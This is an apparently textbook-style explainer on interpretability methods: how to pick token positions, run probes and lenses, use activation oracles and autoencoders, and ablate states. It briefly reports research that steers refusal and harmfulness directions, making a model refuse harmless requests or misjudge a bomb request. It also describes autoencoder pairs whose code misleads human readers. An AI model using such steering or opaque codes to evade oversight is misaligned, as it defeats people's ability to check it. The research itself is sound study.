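| Irrelevant tokens after each phrase | Effect of full stops ÷ effect of phrases |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.29 |
| 10 | 0.63 |
| 18 | 0.92 |
| 22 | 1.15 |

With no filler between the fact and the question, the full stops mattered less than a third as much as the phrases. With 22 tokens of filler, they mattered 15 per cent more than the phrases. The best position to test can therefore change as the text between the fact and the question gets longer. These figures don't show that the model stored more at the full stops, because the ratio would also rise if the phrases mattered less.

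The effect also appeared in real film reviews. Tigges and colleagues selected reviews that the model classified correctly and that contained at least one comma. Removing the sentiment information from every token cut accuracy from 100 to 62 per cent, and removing it only at commas cut accuracy by 18 points, nearly half as much, although the commas could be anywhere in the review.

Later work suggests that punctuation is a good candidate in some models and a poor one in others. *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models* (2025) set states to zero at chosen positions. In the later layers of GPT-2, the model could still answer when almost all states except those at full stops and question marks were set to zero, and it did very badly when those were set to zero instead. In a Gemma model, punctuation was sufficient at three layers, but it was not both sufficient and necessary at any layer.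 Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Microscope*, report that deleting commas, articles and other minor tokens lowers scores on two standard tests, even if the deleted tokens are irrelevant. However, deleting tokens changes the text itself, so scores could fall because the prompt looks odd.

Line breaks play a similar role in structured prompts. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (Wong, Nouwen and Gatt, 2026) gave two models school science questions with four options, each on its own lettered line. At the newline after each option, a probe could predict fairly well whether the model would choose that option. At the newline after the last option, another probe could predict which of the four the model would choose, before the prompt asked for an answer.

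"Which option" can mean the option's place in the list or its letter. These coincide in the usual order, where the third option is always C. Wong and colleagues separated them by shuffling the letters while leaving the option texts in place. At the newline after the last option, the probe could still decode the winning option's place in the list from the middle layers, but not its letter. Close to the answer, in the late layers, it could decode the letter but not the place. A researcher looking for "the model's choice" would therefore have to specify place or letter before choosing which token to test.

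Their swaps add a complication. The prompt ended with "Answer: (", and replacing the information about the winning option had almost no effect at the newline after the last option, though it had a strong effect at the final bracket. Yet the newlines after individual options did matter. Wong and colleagues edited only the signal for whether an option was correct, matching options by letter between the two prompts, and this restored 75 to 87 per cent of the original answer's advantage in a Llama model and 38 to 45 per cent in a Qwen model. When they matched options by content instead, the edit restored almost nothing or made things worse. So two newlines in the same prompt, both of which looked promising to a probe, behaved quite differently under intervention. (Line breaks in verse are candidates too, in studies of rhyme planning such as *Where's the Plan?* (2026).)

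### Template tokens

In a chat, the same few template tokens follow every user message, and the model starts its reply after the last of them. Many studies examine only the prompt's last token, which is usually a template token, on the assumption that it carries all the relevant information.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), Zhao, Huang and colleagues show why this can mislead. They compared the last token of the user's instruction with the last template token, both of which can draw on the entire instruction. They wanted to know whether the state at each token reflected how harmful a request was or whether the model was going to refuse it. Because harmfulness and refusal usually go together, they looked for harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused.

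In one study, researchers located two clusters of states at each token position they tested, one for harmful requests that the model refused and one for harmless requests that it accepted. They then checked which cluster was closer to the states for harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless requests that it refused. These states grouped by whether the request was harmful at the last instruction token, but by whether the model refused at the last template token. A researcher who tested only the last template token could easily have mistaken a representation of refusal for one of harmfulness.

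The last instruction token varies between prompts, which weakens the clustering evidence. If harmful requests tend to end in different words from harmless ones, their states might cluster because of those words. It helps that Zhao and colleagues also intervened on the model's states, using two directions. One leads from harmless to harmful requests at the last instruction token, and the other leads from acceptance to refusal. Pushing the states along either one made the model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone couldn't distinguish the two directions.

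Adding a question to the request did distinguish the harmfulness and refusal directions. The question was "Could this user prompt cause harm?", and the model had to reply "Certainly" if the prompt could cause harm and "No" otherwise. For a request to make a cake, the model normally said "No". A push along the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", whereas a push along the refusal direction generally left it at "No". The second result is ambiguous by itself, because a push towards refusal might also produce "No". The result for a request to make a bomb is clearer. Zhao and colleagues report that the model normally answered "Certainly" and that a push along the refusal direction changed this to "No", which is the wrong answer about harm but the right kind of word for a refusal.

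These results are good evidence that the two directions do different things and that the last instruction token has information about harm, but they don't show that the template token lacks it. An experimenter studying harmfulness should therefore test both positions, using harmful prompts that the model answers and harmless prompts that it refuses.

### Answer tokens and the habit of reading the last token

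Some information concerns the reply itself, such as whether it is correct. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) let four models answer questions freely and trained probes to predict whether each answer was right. In the reply "The capital of Connecticut is Hartford, an iconic city", the exact answer is "Hartford", because changing that word changes whether the reply is correct. Earlier studies had mostly probed the end of the question or reply rather than the exact answer.

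AUC is the probability that a probe ranks a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On trivia questions with a Mistral model, the probe's AUC was 0.76 at the end of the question, 0.71 at the last token of the reply and 0.85 at the last token of the exact answer. On mathematics the three figures were 0.72, 0.74 and 0.92. The advantage of the exact answer isn't always large. With a Llama model on the trivia questions, the AUC was 0.83 there and 0.81 at the end of the reply.

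For the tungsten question, answer tokens can support some claims, but not claims about how the model produced "80", because the state at "80" forms only after the model has produced that token. To find where the model represented 74 while computing the sum, an experimenter should test the colon in "Answer:" or an earlier token.

In *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models*, Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad (2025) object more broadly to the assumption that the last token of a statement holds the signal for whether it is true. In "The city of Riga is in Latvia.", the statement becomes true or false at "Latvia", and the model may not carry this information on to the full stop. They also found that probes trained on last tokens make confident predictions at words like "city" and "of", before the sentence has claimed anything. Across 16 models, these probes did much worse when applied to every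 token in a sentence.

The last token may still hold the signal despite the fall in performance. For most of these probes, the researchers used the highest score from any token as the score for the whole sentence, so one spurious high score at "city" could outweigh a correct score at the full stop. But a probe that gives a high truth score at "city" is clearly also responding to something other than truth, and a researcher who tests only the full stop would not discover this.

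### A procedure for choosing

The claim should determine the candidate tokens. If the claim is that the model represents 74 at the fourth dot, for example, the table gives a reasonable set of positions to test.

| Position | Reason to include it | Role |
|---|---|---|
| Fourth dot | The claim names it | Candidate |
| Last piece of "tungsten" | The model first has what it needs for 74 | Candidate |
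| Question mark | It closes the question, and punctuation often gathers information | Candidate |
| Colon in "Answer:" | The model produces the sum from here | Candidate |
| The first "number" | It comes before "tungsten", so it cannot hold 74 | Control |
| "of" before "carbon" | It could hold 74 but has no obvious reason to | Control |
| The other nine dots | They are the same token and also follow the question | Control |

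Each control checks for a different problem. The model's state at the first "number" is the same whichever element follows, so a probe there should perform at chance and a swap should have no effect. Any other result points to a mistake in the code or the data. If the method also finds 74 at "of", the number may be spread widely through the prompt, or the method may be too permissive. If it finds 74 at all ten dots, the experimenter can say that the dots carry the number but has no grounds for singling out the fourth one.

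The experimenter should write down the positions, the layers and the measure of success before running the test. Each position should be given as a rule, such as "the last token of the first element's name", rather than as a number. "Tungsten" and "gold" may split into different numbers of tokens, so the ninth token may belong to a different word in each prompt. The experimenter should also print the tokens of a few prompts and check by eye that the rule picks out the right ones.

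If no one knows in advance which layers to try, the experimenter can explore freely on one set of questions and then test the chosen position and layer on another. Orgad and colleagues chose the best layer for each position this way, using separate validation data. With element sums, the two sets should have no elements in common. Testing on fresh questions also gives a fairer estimate of the effect size, since the best of many noisy scores is usually partly due to luck.

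If the search and the test use the same questions, the threshold for success has to account for the number of tests in the search. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) takes its name from a 2009 brain-imaging study in which researchers scanned a dead salmon and, without correcting for the number of places they had looked, found apparent brain activity. A search over ten dots and three other candidate tokens at 60 layers involves 780 tests. At the usual 5 per cent level, about 39 of them would succeed by chance even if none of the tokens carried the representation.

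The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5 per cent by the number of tests. Each of the 780 would then need a p-value below about 0.00006. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict, and *How Transformers Reject Wrong Answers* applies it across the layers of each model. It sorts the m p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest k for which

p(k) ≤ (k / m) × q

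where q is the share of false findings that the experimenter will tolerate on average. The k smallest p-values then count as findings. Take five positions with invented p-values of 0.001, 0.012, 0.021, 0.039 and 0.30, and let q be 0.05. The thresholds are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.05, so the first four positions pass. Under Bonferroni, every p-value would have to be below 0.01, and only the first would pass.

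The Benjamini–Hochberg correction suits a map of where information appears, because a few wrong cells do little harm. Bonferroni is better for a claim about one token, since that token might be one of the false findings that Benjamini–Hochberg allows. The correction has to cover every position considered, so if the fourth dot was chosen because it gave the best reading of ten, it has to cover all ten, even if the final report mentions only one.

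A Bonferroni correction can be too strict when neighbouring layers have similar states, because searching 60 layers then gives far fewer than 60 independent chances of a lucky result. A permutation test accounts for this similarity. The experimenter shuffles the correct answers among the questions, repeats the whole search over positions and layers, and records the best score. After 1,000 shuffles, the best score with the unshuffled answers should beat at least 950 of the recorded scores.

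## Reading a token's state with probes and lenses

After choosing a position and a layer, an experimenter has to find out whether the state there contains the information in question, such as the number 74. The state is a list of 7,000 numbers that people can't read directly, so the experimenter needs a tool to interpret it. A probe is trained to do this on labelled examples, and a lens uses the model's own output layer to turn the state into a ranked list of words. Some newer tools produce a description in sentences. All of these tools can produce "74" from a state that doesn't contain it, so most of the effort goes into controls that check for this.

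### Training a linear probe

Suppose the claim is that the fourth dot holds tungsten's atomic number at layer 40. The whole number is awkward to probe for because each number belongs to only one element. The last digit is easier because elements with little else in common share it. Beryllium, silicon, chromium, selenium, ruthenium, xenon, gadolinium and tungsten all have atomic numbers ending in 4.

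The experimenter combines 60 first elements, six for each last digit, with 50 second elements. That makes 3,000 sums. They run the model on each sum, save the state at the fourth dot at layer 40, and label it with the last digit of the first element's number. A linear probe then computes

p = softmax(Ah + b)

where h is the saved state, A is a grid of 10 × 7,000 weights and b is a list of ten constants. Ah + b gives one score per digit, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. Training adjusts A and b on 2,000 of the sums until the right digits get high probabilities, and it leaves the model itself alone. The experimenter then tests the probe on the other 1,000 sums, where guessing would get about 10 per cent right.

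If the probe gets 800 right, its accuracy p is 80 per cent, and that figure needs an interval. The Wilson interval is a good default:

(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

With n = 1,000 and z = 1.96, the formula gives an interval of 77 to 82 per cent. But it assumes the sums are independent, and these sums share elements. In the extreme case, the probe is always right on 48 elements and always wrong on 12. The effective sample is then 60 elements, with 48 correct, and the interval widens to 68 to 88 per cent.

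### What the probe may have learned instead

Belinkov (2021), in *Probing Classifiers*, imagines a probe that scores 87.8 and asks whether that is high or low. We can't tell without knowing what the same procedure would score if the token's state lacked the property.

The easiest check is to shuffle the labels among the sums, so that tungsten has a 4 in one sum and a 9 in the next, and retrain the probe. Accuracy should drop to about 10 per cent. If it doesn't, some test sums may have slipped into the training set, or one digit may be much more common than the others. Shuffling can't expose a probe that memorises elements, though, because no element keeps a consistent digit for the probe to memorise.

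Memorising is the more serious danger here. If a probe can recognise the element from the dot's state, it can memorise the digit for that element, even if the state doesn't encode the digit. With 7,000 weights per digit and only 60 elements, the probe has plenty of capacity to do this.

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a test for memorising. They probed ELMo, an older language model, for parts of speech. As *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) explains, a probe can get "walk" right by learning that this word goes with "verb", without using its role in the sentence. Hewitt and Liang's control task therefore gives every word one of the 45 part-of-speech tags at random and keeps that tag wherever the word occurs. A probe can do well only by recognising words and memorising their tags. They define

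selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

| Probe | Real tags (%) | Random tags (%) | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes are about equally accurate on the real tags. The large network is almost as accurate on meaningless tags, so its 97.3 per cent is poor evidence about ELMo. Shrinking the network made it more selective with almost no loss of accuracy. Dropout, then the most popular way to restrain a probe, didn't reliably make probes more selective.

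For the element sums, the control gives each element a fixed random digit, so tungsten might be a 9 in all 50 of its sums. In an invented example, a probe at one dot scores 92 per cent with the real digits and 85 per cent with random ones, while a probe at another dot scores 80 and 50. Their selectivities are 7 and 30 points, so the second probe's result is the stronger evidence. The first probe reached 85 per cent on random digits by memorising each element's digit, and it could have got most of its 92 per cent the same way. The second probe also memorises, since 50 per cent is well above chance, but memorising doesn't account for the other 30 points. The first probe may still be reading a real digit, but the control shows that it doesn't have to be.

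A single random assignment may happen to be easy or hard, so it's worth repeating the control perhaps 20 times. If scores on the random digits range from 78 to 91 per cent, a score of 92 hardly stands out.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that fixing one label per word removes the ambiguity of real language, which can make the control task trivial. This matters little for atomic numbers, because tungsten has the same number in every sentence. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found another problem with the control task. Accuracy on random tags fell substantially when the probed model had random weights, so it depends on the states as well as the probe. A high control score is therefore also evidence about the states. If the probe gets 85 per cent with random digits, the dot's state must identify the element fairly well.

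A more direct remedy for memorising is to train the probe on 40 elements and test it on the other 20. If the probe wasn't trained on tungsten and still outputs 4, it must be using something that tungsten's state shares with those of silicon and xenon. The test uses the last digit because elements 70 to 79 are all heavy metals, and a probe for the tens digit could pass by detecting that. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model might store each number in its own unrelated pattern, leaving the probe nothing to carry over to new elements.

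It also helps to train the same probe on an untrained model, which has the same architecture but random weights. An untrained model has learned no atomic numbers, so whatever the probe scores there comes from the prompts or the labels. That score can still be high, because random attention carries traces of "tungsten" to the dots and a probe can do well with traces. In Hewitt and Liang's experiments, a linear probe scored 96.3 per cent on untrained layers placed on top of ELMo's word vectors and 96.6 per cent on ELMo's second trained layer. The two accuracies are almost the same, but selectivity was 20.6 for the untrained layers and 31.4 for the trained one, which suggests that the probe relied less on recognising words when it read the trained layer.

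### Comparing positions

To test a claim about the fourth dot, the experimenter should also train a fresh probe at each control position, with the same data and settings. Reusing the fourth dot's probe isn't enough, because the seventh dot might hold the same digit in a different format. The reused probe would then fail there even though a fresh one would succeed, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that the fourth dot was special.

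Suppose newly trained probes can decode the digit at the fourth dot and at every token after it. Being the first of these tokens doesn't show that the fourth dot has a special role. The model may have copied the digit from there to the later dots, or it may have derived the digit separately at each dot from "tungsten". It may also use only the copy at the colon.

Pooling over positions removes the evidence of which position carries the representation. Baherwani and colleagues averaged the states across their filler, so their probe may have succeeded because each position contributed a little. Counting a success whenever 74 appears at any dot is worse, because every dot adds another chance of a false hit. If each dot has a 5 per cent chance of a false hit and the errors are independent, about 40 per cent of prompts with ten dots will have at least one.

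Pooling over layers has a similar effect. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee and colleagues counted how many items from a list of unrelated words they could read at each comma. They found around six when they counted a word that appeared at any of the middle and later layers, but only one or two at a single layer.

### The logit lens and the Jacobian lens

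A probe can find only the property that the experimenter trained it to find. A lens needs no labels, and it can return any word in the model's vocabulary. The simplest version is the logit lens:

logit lens(h) = softmax(W norm(h))

Here W is the matrix that turns the model's final state into one score per vocabulary token, and norm is the rescaling that comes before it. The logit lens treats a state from layer 40 as if it came from the last layer. This works well in late layers but often fails earlier, because the model may store the same content differently at different depths. In a toy model whose states have two numbers, layer 40 might mark "74" with a large first number, as in (3, 0), while the output layer scores "74" by the second number, so the logit lens would miss it.

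Gurnee and colleagues correct for this with the Jacobian lens. A Jacobian is a table of how much each number in one vector changes when each number in another changes slightly. They compute it from the state at position i and layer l to the final state at position j, and average:

J(l) = average of ∂h(j, final) / ∂h(i, l), over prompts and over all i and j with j ≥ i

Jacobian lens(h) = softmax(W norm(J(l)h))

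In the toy model, J would turn (3, 0) into (0, 3), and the output layer would then produce "74". If J leaves the state unchanged, the formula reduces to the logit lens.

The average is taken over 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. Averaging matters because a state's effect depends on what the model is doing with it. For example, strengthening the representation of 74 should make "80" more likely in the tungsten sum, but "74" more likely in a prompt that asks only for tungsten's atomic number. Averaging over many unrelated texts reduces the influence of these particular uses and keeps the state's general tendency to make the model say the word itself, now or later.

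The two lenses agree in the last several layers. On one prompt that required the model to work out a planet and then its colour, the Jacobian lens gave "color", "Mars" and "red", in that order across the layers. The logit lens gave meaningless fragments until the later layers, where it gave "Mars" and "red". A third method, the tuned lens, which researchers train to match the model's final prediction, gave "red" from early on and mostly skipped "Mars". It predicts the model's output better than the other two, which makes it the least useful for finding an intermediate value.

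One of the paper's illustrations uses the prompt "Count to five and introspect deeply." As Claude Sonnet 4.5 counts, the Jacobian lens shows "halfway" and "done", along with "thoughts", "consciousness" and "AI". In the final few layers, the next token replaces these words. The words about introspection could just echo the prompt. "Halfway" and "done" are more interesting because they appear in neither the prompt nor the reply. But this is a single example, and the researchers chose which words to track.

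In an arithmetic example closer to the tungsten sum, Claude Opus 4.5 received "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" and had to answer immediately. At the last token of the prompt, 21 reached the top of the ranking about 71 per cent of the way through the layers and 42 at about 79 per cent. The answer, 49, ranked first only in the final layers. The same position therefore held all three values, each at a different depth.

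The Jacobian lens has some clear limits:

- It has one vector per vocabulary token, so it can give "blackmail" only as the fragment "black". *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) offers a way to score longer phrases, and it checks the method by swapping states and seeing whether the ranking follows.
- In roughly the first third of the layers, the readings are mostly noise. Gurnee and colleagues don't know whether those layers lack nameable content or the lens fails to read it.
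- A list of words doesn't say how they belong together. If 74 and 6 both appear at a dot, the lens doesn't show which number goes with tungsten.
- Numbers may suit it badly. Of four categories that Gurnee and colleagues tested, number words matched their lens vectors least well. Perhaps the model handles small integers in some other format, so failing to find "74" is weak evidence that the state lacks it.

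Someone reading a ranked list can also easily pick out whatever seems to fit. The experimenter should therefore name the target word beforehand and compare how often it appears with how often other numbers do.

### A concept held while the model copies a sentence

Lens readings are most striking when they are unrelated to the text at that position. Gurnee and colleagues told Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while it copied a sentence about a painting that hung crookedly. At "ook", a piece of "crookedly", the lens ranked "orange" first over a range of layers. The next piece, "edly", ranked first only in the last few layers. In many such trials, the target concept almost never appeared unless the prompt mentioned it. But mentioning the concept without an instruction to think about it worked nearly as well as the instruction. The reading is good evidence that the state at "ook" contained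 something about oranges, and weaker evidence that the model was concentrating on them.

The researchers then gave the model two things to think about while it copied a sentence. With citrus fruits and farm animals, both often appeared at the same token. Where one was in the top ten, the other was too in 46 per cent of cases, close to the 53 per cent in a shuffled comparison. With a concept such as citrus fruits and the problem 3² − 2, the figure was 9 per cent, against 29 per cent in the comparison. In one example, the fruit appeared at "ook" and the answer, seven, appeared at "on", so an experimenter who read only "ook" would have missed the arithmetic. Adding a second task also reduced how often the answer reached the top five anywhere in the copied sentence, from 95 per cent of trials to 72 per cent.

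Gurnee and colleagues also changed the model's states directly, rather than only its instructions. They told the model that someone might have implanted a thought in it, and added the lens vector for a word such as "lightning" to the states across the user's message. In about 54 per cent of trials the model named the word, and it did so only at the point in its reply where it had to say what it had detected. The researchers then switched off some of the model's attention heads, the parallel units that carry out attention. Switching off the 1 per cent of middle- and late-layer heads that were best at relaying lens vectors cut the rate to 9 per cent, whereas switching off the same number of random heads did not lower it. So the word probably reached the reply through attention to the user's message. However, the researchers had added the vector at every token of that message, so the result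 doesn't show which token the model used.

### Tools that describe a state in sentences

*Building Better Activation Oracles* (2026) defines an activation oracle as a language model fine-tuned to take another model's states as input and answer questions about them. We could give the oracle the fourth dot's state and ask which number the other model is using. If it answered "74", the answer might come from what the paper calls text inversion, in which the oracle reconstructs the surrounding text from the state and answers from that. For example, the oracle could recover only the word "tungsten" and supply the 74 from its own knowledge of chemistry.

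As a control, one could ask the same question about a dot that follows a question on tungsten's colour. If the oracle still answers 74, it may well be supplying the number from its own knowledge. A second control is to check whether the oracle does better than simply questioning the model. In an informal test in *Activation Oracles* (2025), an oracle flagged two of three factual errors in a model's description of a film, but asking the model follow-up questions worked about as well.

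An oracle's answers also come with no indication of confidence. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) describes earlier work in which about half of an oracle's free-text answers were too generic to check. As a partial remedy, the paper describes sampling several answers and keeping only those that agree. This removes invented answers that change from sample to sample, but an oracle that always infers 74 from "tungsten" would still pass.

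Natural language autoencoders don't need questions. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, train a pair of models. One turns a state h into a description z, and the other tries to rebuild the state from the description alone. Training reduces the average squared error, ‖h − rebuilt h‖², and the researchers report the result as

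variance explained = 1 − (average squared error / average squared distance of h from the mean state)

A score of 0 means the description is no better than always guessing the mean state, and 1 means perfect recovery. Their autoencoders reach 0.6 to 0.8.

This score doesn't guarantee that the descriptions are true. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) points out that both models are first trained on Claude's summaries of the text before each state. In one test on a Qwen model, *how robust are natural language autoencoders* instead started an autoencoder from deliberately implausible descriptions, such as calling a baking recipe a text about dogs. After training, it rebuilt states nearly as well as a normal autoencoder, although 99.3 per cent of its statements were implausible. The two models apparently used a code that works between them but misleads human readers.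 Lek, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations*, found that ordinary training makes descriptions more useful for predicting a model's behaviour but also adds more unsupported details. They could reduce those details by using a different reward.

Researchers catch many invented claims by checking descriptions against the text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that false claims usually get the theme right but the specifics wrong. For example, a description might name a particular king when the text mentions only his dynasty. Claims that recur at several neighbouring tokens are more likely to be true, but this helps least with a claim about one token, since a fact held only at the fourth dot wouldn't recur. Checking the text doesn't help either with a claim that the model has computed 74, because the prompt never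 mentions that number.

Editing the description gives a stronger test because it can link the description of a single token's state to the model's behaviour, which few of these readings do. At the end of a couplet's first line, one description suggested that Claude Opus 4.6 planned to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse, rebuilt a state from each version, and added the difference between the two states to the real state at that line break alone. The edit succeeded about half the time, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings.

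Feeding in more positions makes the problem of location worse. When *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) gave the describing model 12 consecutive states instead of one, its descriptions copied an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the text, up from 2.8. A model given the last 12 tokens of text instead of a description explained 0.64 of the variance, compared with about 0.8 for the autoencoder. Much of a good score can therefore come from repeating nearby text.

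### What a successful reading shows

Suppose the last-digit probe scores 80 per cent on elements it never saw in training, but scores near chance on the untrained model and no better than chance at the first "number" token in the question. The experimenter can then say that the last digit of the first atomic number is decodable from the fourth dot at layer 40, in prompts of this form. To claim that 74 is decodable, they would also need to decode the tens digit, with a control for heavy metals.

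A failed reading is weaker evidence than a successful one, because the probe may have had too little data, or the information may be there in a form that a linear probe can't use. Hewitt and Liang found that a small neural network was more accurate than a simpler probe at recovering which word in a sentence depends on which, even after they tuned the network for selectivity.

A lens and a probe can also disagree when both readings are sound. Gurnee and colleagues showed Sonnet 4.5 some JavaScript and told it to imagine that the code was Python. "Python" rose sharply in the lens ranking, but the reading barely changed on a probe for real Python code, from which the researchers had removed everything the lens could read. Conversely, a sentence in the past tense shifted the tense probe's reading by six standard deviations while "past" stayed far down the lens ranking. A lens detects what a state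 disposes the model to say, while a probe can detect information that has no such effect.

Finding information in a token's state with a probe or a lens doesn't show that the model uses it. Belinkov's main criticism of probing is that researchers train the probe separately from the model, so the probe can detect information that the model doesn't use for its predictions. In one study that Belinkov describes, researchers trained models on data in which a property never varied and so couldn't help with the task. Probes could still learn to predict the property from the models' states.

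A lens reading also doesn't show that the model uses the representation, even though lenses are built from the average effects of states on outputs. When Sonnet 4.5 had silently chosen a sport, the lens gave "Soccer" just before the model named it. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) points out that this alone is a correlation, and compares it to a scoreboard that tracks a game without affecting it. The researchers showed that the model's answer depended on the "Soccer" vector by replacing it with the "Rugby" vector at every position.

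## Removing a token's state or blocking access to it

An experimenter can test whether the answer depends on the fourth dot's state by removing that state and asking the tungsten question again. There are several ways to remove it, and they test different things because each leaves something different in its place.

### Four kinds of removal

| Operation | What later positions find at the fourth dot | What it tests |
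|---|---|---|
| Delete the dot from the text | No dot, and everything after it moves forward one place | Whether the model needs that many dots |
| Replace its state with zeros | A vector that the model never produces by itself | Whether the model needs anything from that state, including its ordinary features |
| Replace its state with an average, or with a state from another prompt | A realistic or nearly realistic dot without this question's details | Whether the answer depends on what this question put there |
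| Block later positions from attending to it | Nothing they can read, though the dot keeps its place | Whether later positions need to read from it |

Deleting the dot requires no access to the model's states, but it shifts every later token, and that shift alone may change those tokens' states. The original and edited prompts also no longer line up token by token. Because of this misalignment, Garg and Beck (2026) left deleted words out of their patching experiments on pretrained models in *Spontaneous Context Restoration*, which studied models that answer correctly from damaged prompts. Since models can do this, an unchanged answer after deleting a word may only mean that the model could infer what was missing.

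Replacing the state with zeros keeps every token in place, but it can distort attention at the next layer. In many models, a state of zeros gives a key of zeros at that layer, so every later position's attention score for the dot is 0. This score can be relatively high. Softmax assigns attention in proportion to e^score, so if the other tokens score −3, the dot gets about 20 times as much attention as each of them. Its value is also zero, so the dot contributes nothing while reducing the contribution of the other tokens.

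An average over many element questions is closer to a normal state. It keeps what the questions have in common at the fourth dot, such as the count of dots so far, and removes most of what differs between them. The choice of questions matters. If they all begin with tungsten, the average keeps 74 and removes only what depends on the second element. A state from one randomly chosen prompt is fully realistic, but it brings its own content. If it comes from a question about gold, the drop in accuracy combines the loss of 74 with the arrival of 79. (Choosing the other prompt deliberately turns the removal into a swap, which needs its own checks.)

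Experimenters usually block attention to the dot by setting its attention scores to minus infinity before softmax. This reduces the dot's share of attention to zero and increases the other tokens' shares. If the dot had 20 per cent of a position's attention, every other token's share rises by a quarter. Blocking attention from all later positions at all layers has the same effect as deleting the dot but leaving a gap in the position numbers. Later tokens therefore keep their positions, and the experimenter can distinguish the effect of removing the fourth dot from that of removing the seventh. A narrower block tests a particular route. If only "Answer:" can't attend to the fourth dot, information about 74 can still reach "Answer:" through the fifth.

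An experimenter can also stop the filler tokens from attending to earlier text. Baherwani and colleagues did this for all earlier text, and also ran narrower tests on multiplication with counting filler. In those tests, accuracy fell from 50.8 to 48.1 per cent when the filler tokens could not attend to one another, and from 50.4 to 49.5 per cent when they could not attend to the question. The researchers suggest that the filler tokens build on each other. But accuracy with unblocked filler varied from 47.2 to 50.8 per cent across these tests, so a difference of two or three points is weak evidence.

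### When accuracy falls for another reason

If accuracy falls after a removal, the obvious conclusion is that the token carried something the model needed. The replacement itself could also have caused the errors. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, give a useful way to think about this. They had four models judge factual statements as true or false, paired each true statement with a false version, and studied single neurons whose values differ between the two. If a neuron has value a on one prompt and a′ on its partner, with midpoint m, then replacing its value with v gives a dose of

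λ = 2(m − v) / (a′ − a)

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between true and false, and −1 gives the neuron its value on the paired statement. If the neuron has value 5 on the true statement and 3 on the false one (invented numbers), setting its value to zero in the true case gives a dose of −4, which pushes it well past the value for "false". In the false case, setting it to zero gives a dose of +4, which exaggerates the correct signal. An operation meant only to remove the signal could therefore damage half the answers and strengthen the other half.

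An average does better, since its dose is close to 0 over the whole dataset, but individual pairs can still receive large doses if their two values are close together. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) describes a case where averages misled researchers in another way, because replacing components with their averages could make the part of the model under study perform better than the full model.

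The second worry is that the token may be an attention sink, a token that receives a lot of attention but holds little information. Softmax makes each head's attention weights sum to 1 even when nothing in the text is relevant, and a common explanation for sinks is that heads put the spare attention on a few unimportant tokens. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang et al., 2026) reports that in widely used models the first token often gets the most attention in 98 per cent of heads. Delimiters and words with little meaning can also be sinks. These include the line breaks, punctuation and template tokens that are otherwise good candidates for storing information.

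Removing an attention sink can severely damage a model's predictions. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) recounts how researchers discovered this when they tried to save memory by keeping only the most recent part of the KV cache. The models worked until the first few tokens dropped out. Perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, then rose by orders of magnitude, and keeping four initial tokens brought it back down. A simple ablation would have made those tokens look like the most informative in the text.

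Sinks may also have a function of their own. Cunningham and Muça Cirone (*Contribution Weights*, 2026) shrank the first token's value vector towards zero in Llama 3.1 8B, and perplexity rose steadily. That vector points slightly away from those of the other tokens, and they propose that it cancels the noise from many small, irrelevant shares of attention. When they compared ways of ranking tokens by importance, they did not remove sinks, because the damage would have confounded the results. But removing a sink may not do harm if another can replace it. *VisiPruner* (2025) reports one example, from a model that handles images and text, in which removing the sinks in the image moved nearly all their attention to sinks in the system prompt.

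An experimenter should therefore check whether the fourth dot is a sink before removing it. Su and colleagues count a token as a sink if the total attention it receives from all positions is more than some multiple τ of the average. They mention a τ of 1,000, which can't work for short prompts. The attention from each position sums to 1, so the average total received is exactly 1, and no token in the 30-token tungsten prompt can receive more than 30. The experimenter would need a lower threshold or a comparison with the first token. Cunningham and Muça Cirone treated a token as a sink if its cosine similarity with the marker that opens the text was above 0.95.

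High attention to a token isn't enough to show that it carries a particular representation. In DeepSeek V3, Brauer and colleagues found that adding ten dots cut the answer position's attention to the question from 15.8 per cent to 3 or 4 per cent at layer 40, while the dots received 13 per cent. The dots could be relaying the question or just absorbing attention. Brauer and colleagues reject the second explanation because swapping the dots' keys and values between questions moves the model towards the other question's answer, which shouldn't happen if the dots only absorb attention.

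### When accuracy holds although the token mattered

The simplest explanation for a misleading null result is that the removal came too late. If later tokens read 74 from the fourth dot at layer 42, replacing the dot's state at layer 50 will change nothing. Garg and Beck saw information move between positions in this way in a ten-layer model they trained on number sequences. They damaged some of the numbers, then restored the undamaged states at different positions and layers. At the first layer, restoring the state at a damaged number's position had about 20 times as much effect as restoring it at an undamaged number's position. By the fourth or fifth layer, the undamaged numbers' positions had the larger effect. A removal meant to show that a token doesn't matter should therefore start before the information could have formed there and continue through all later layers.

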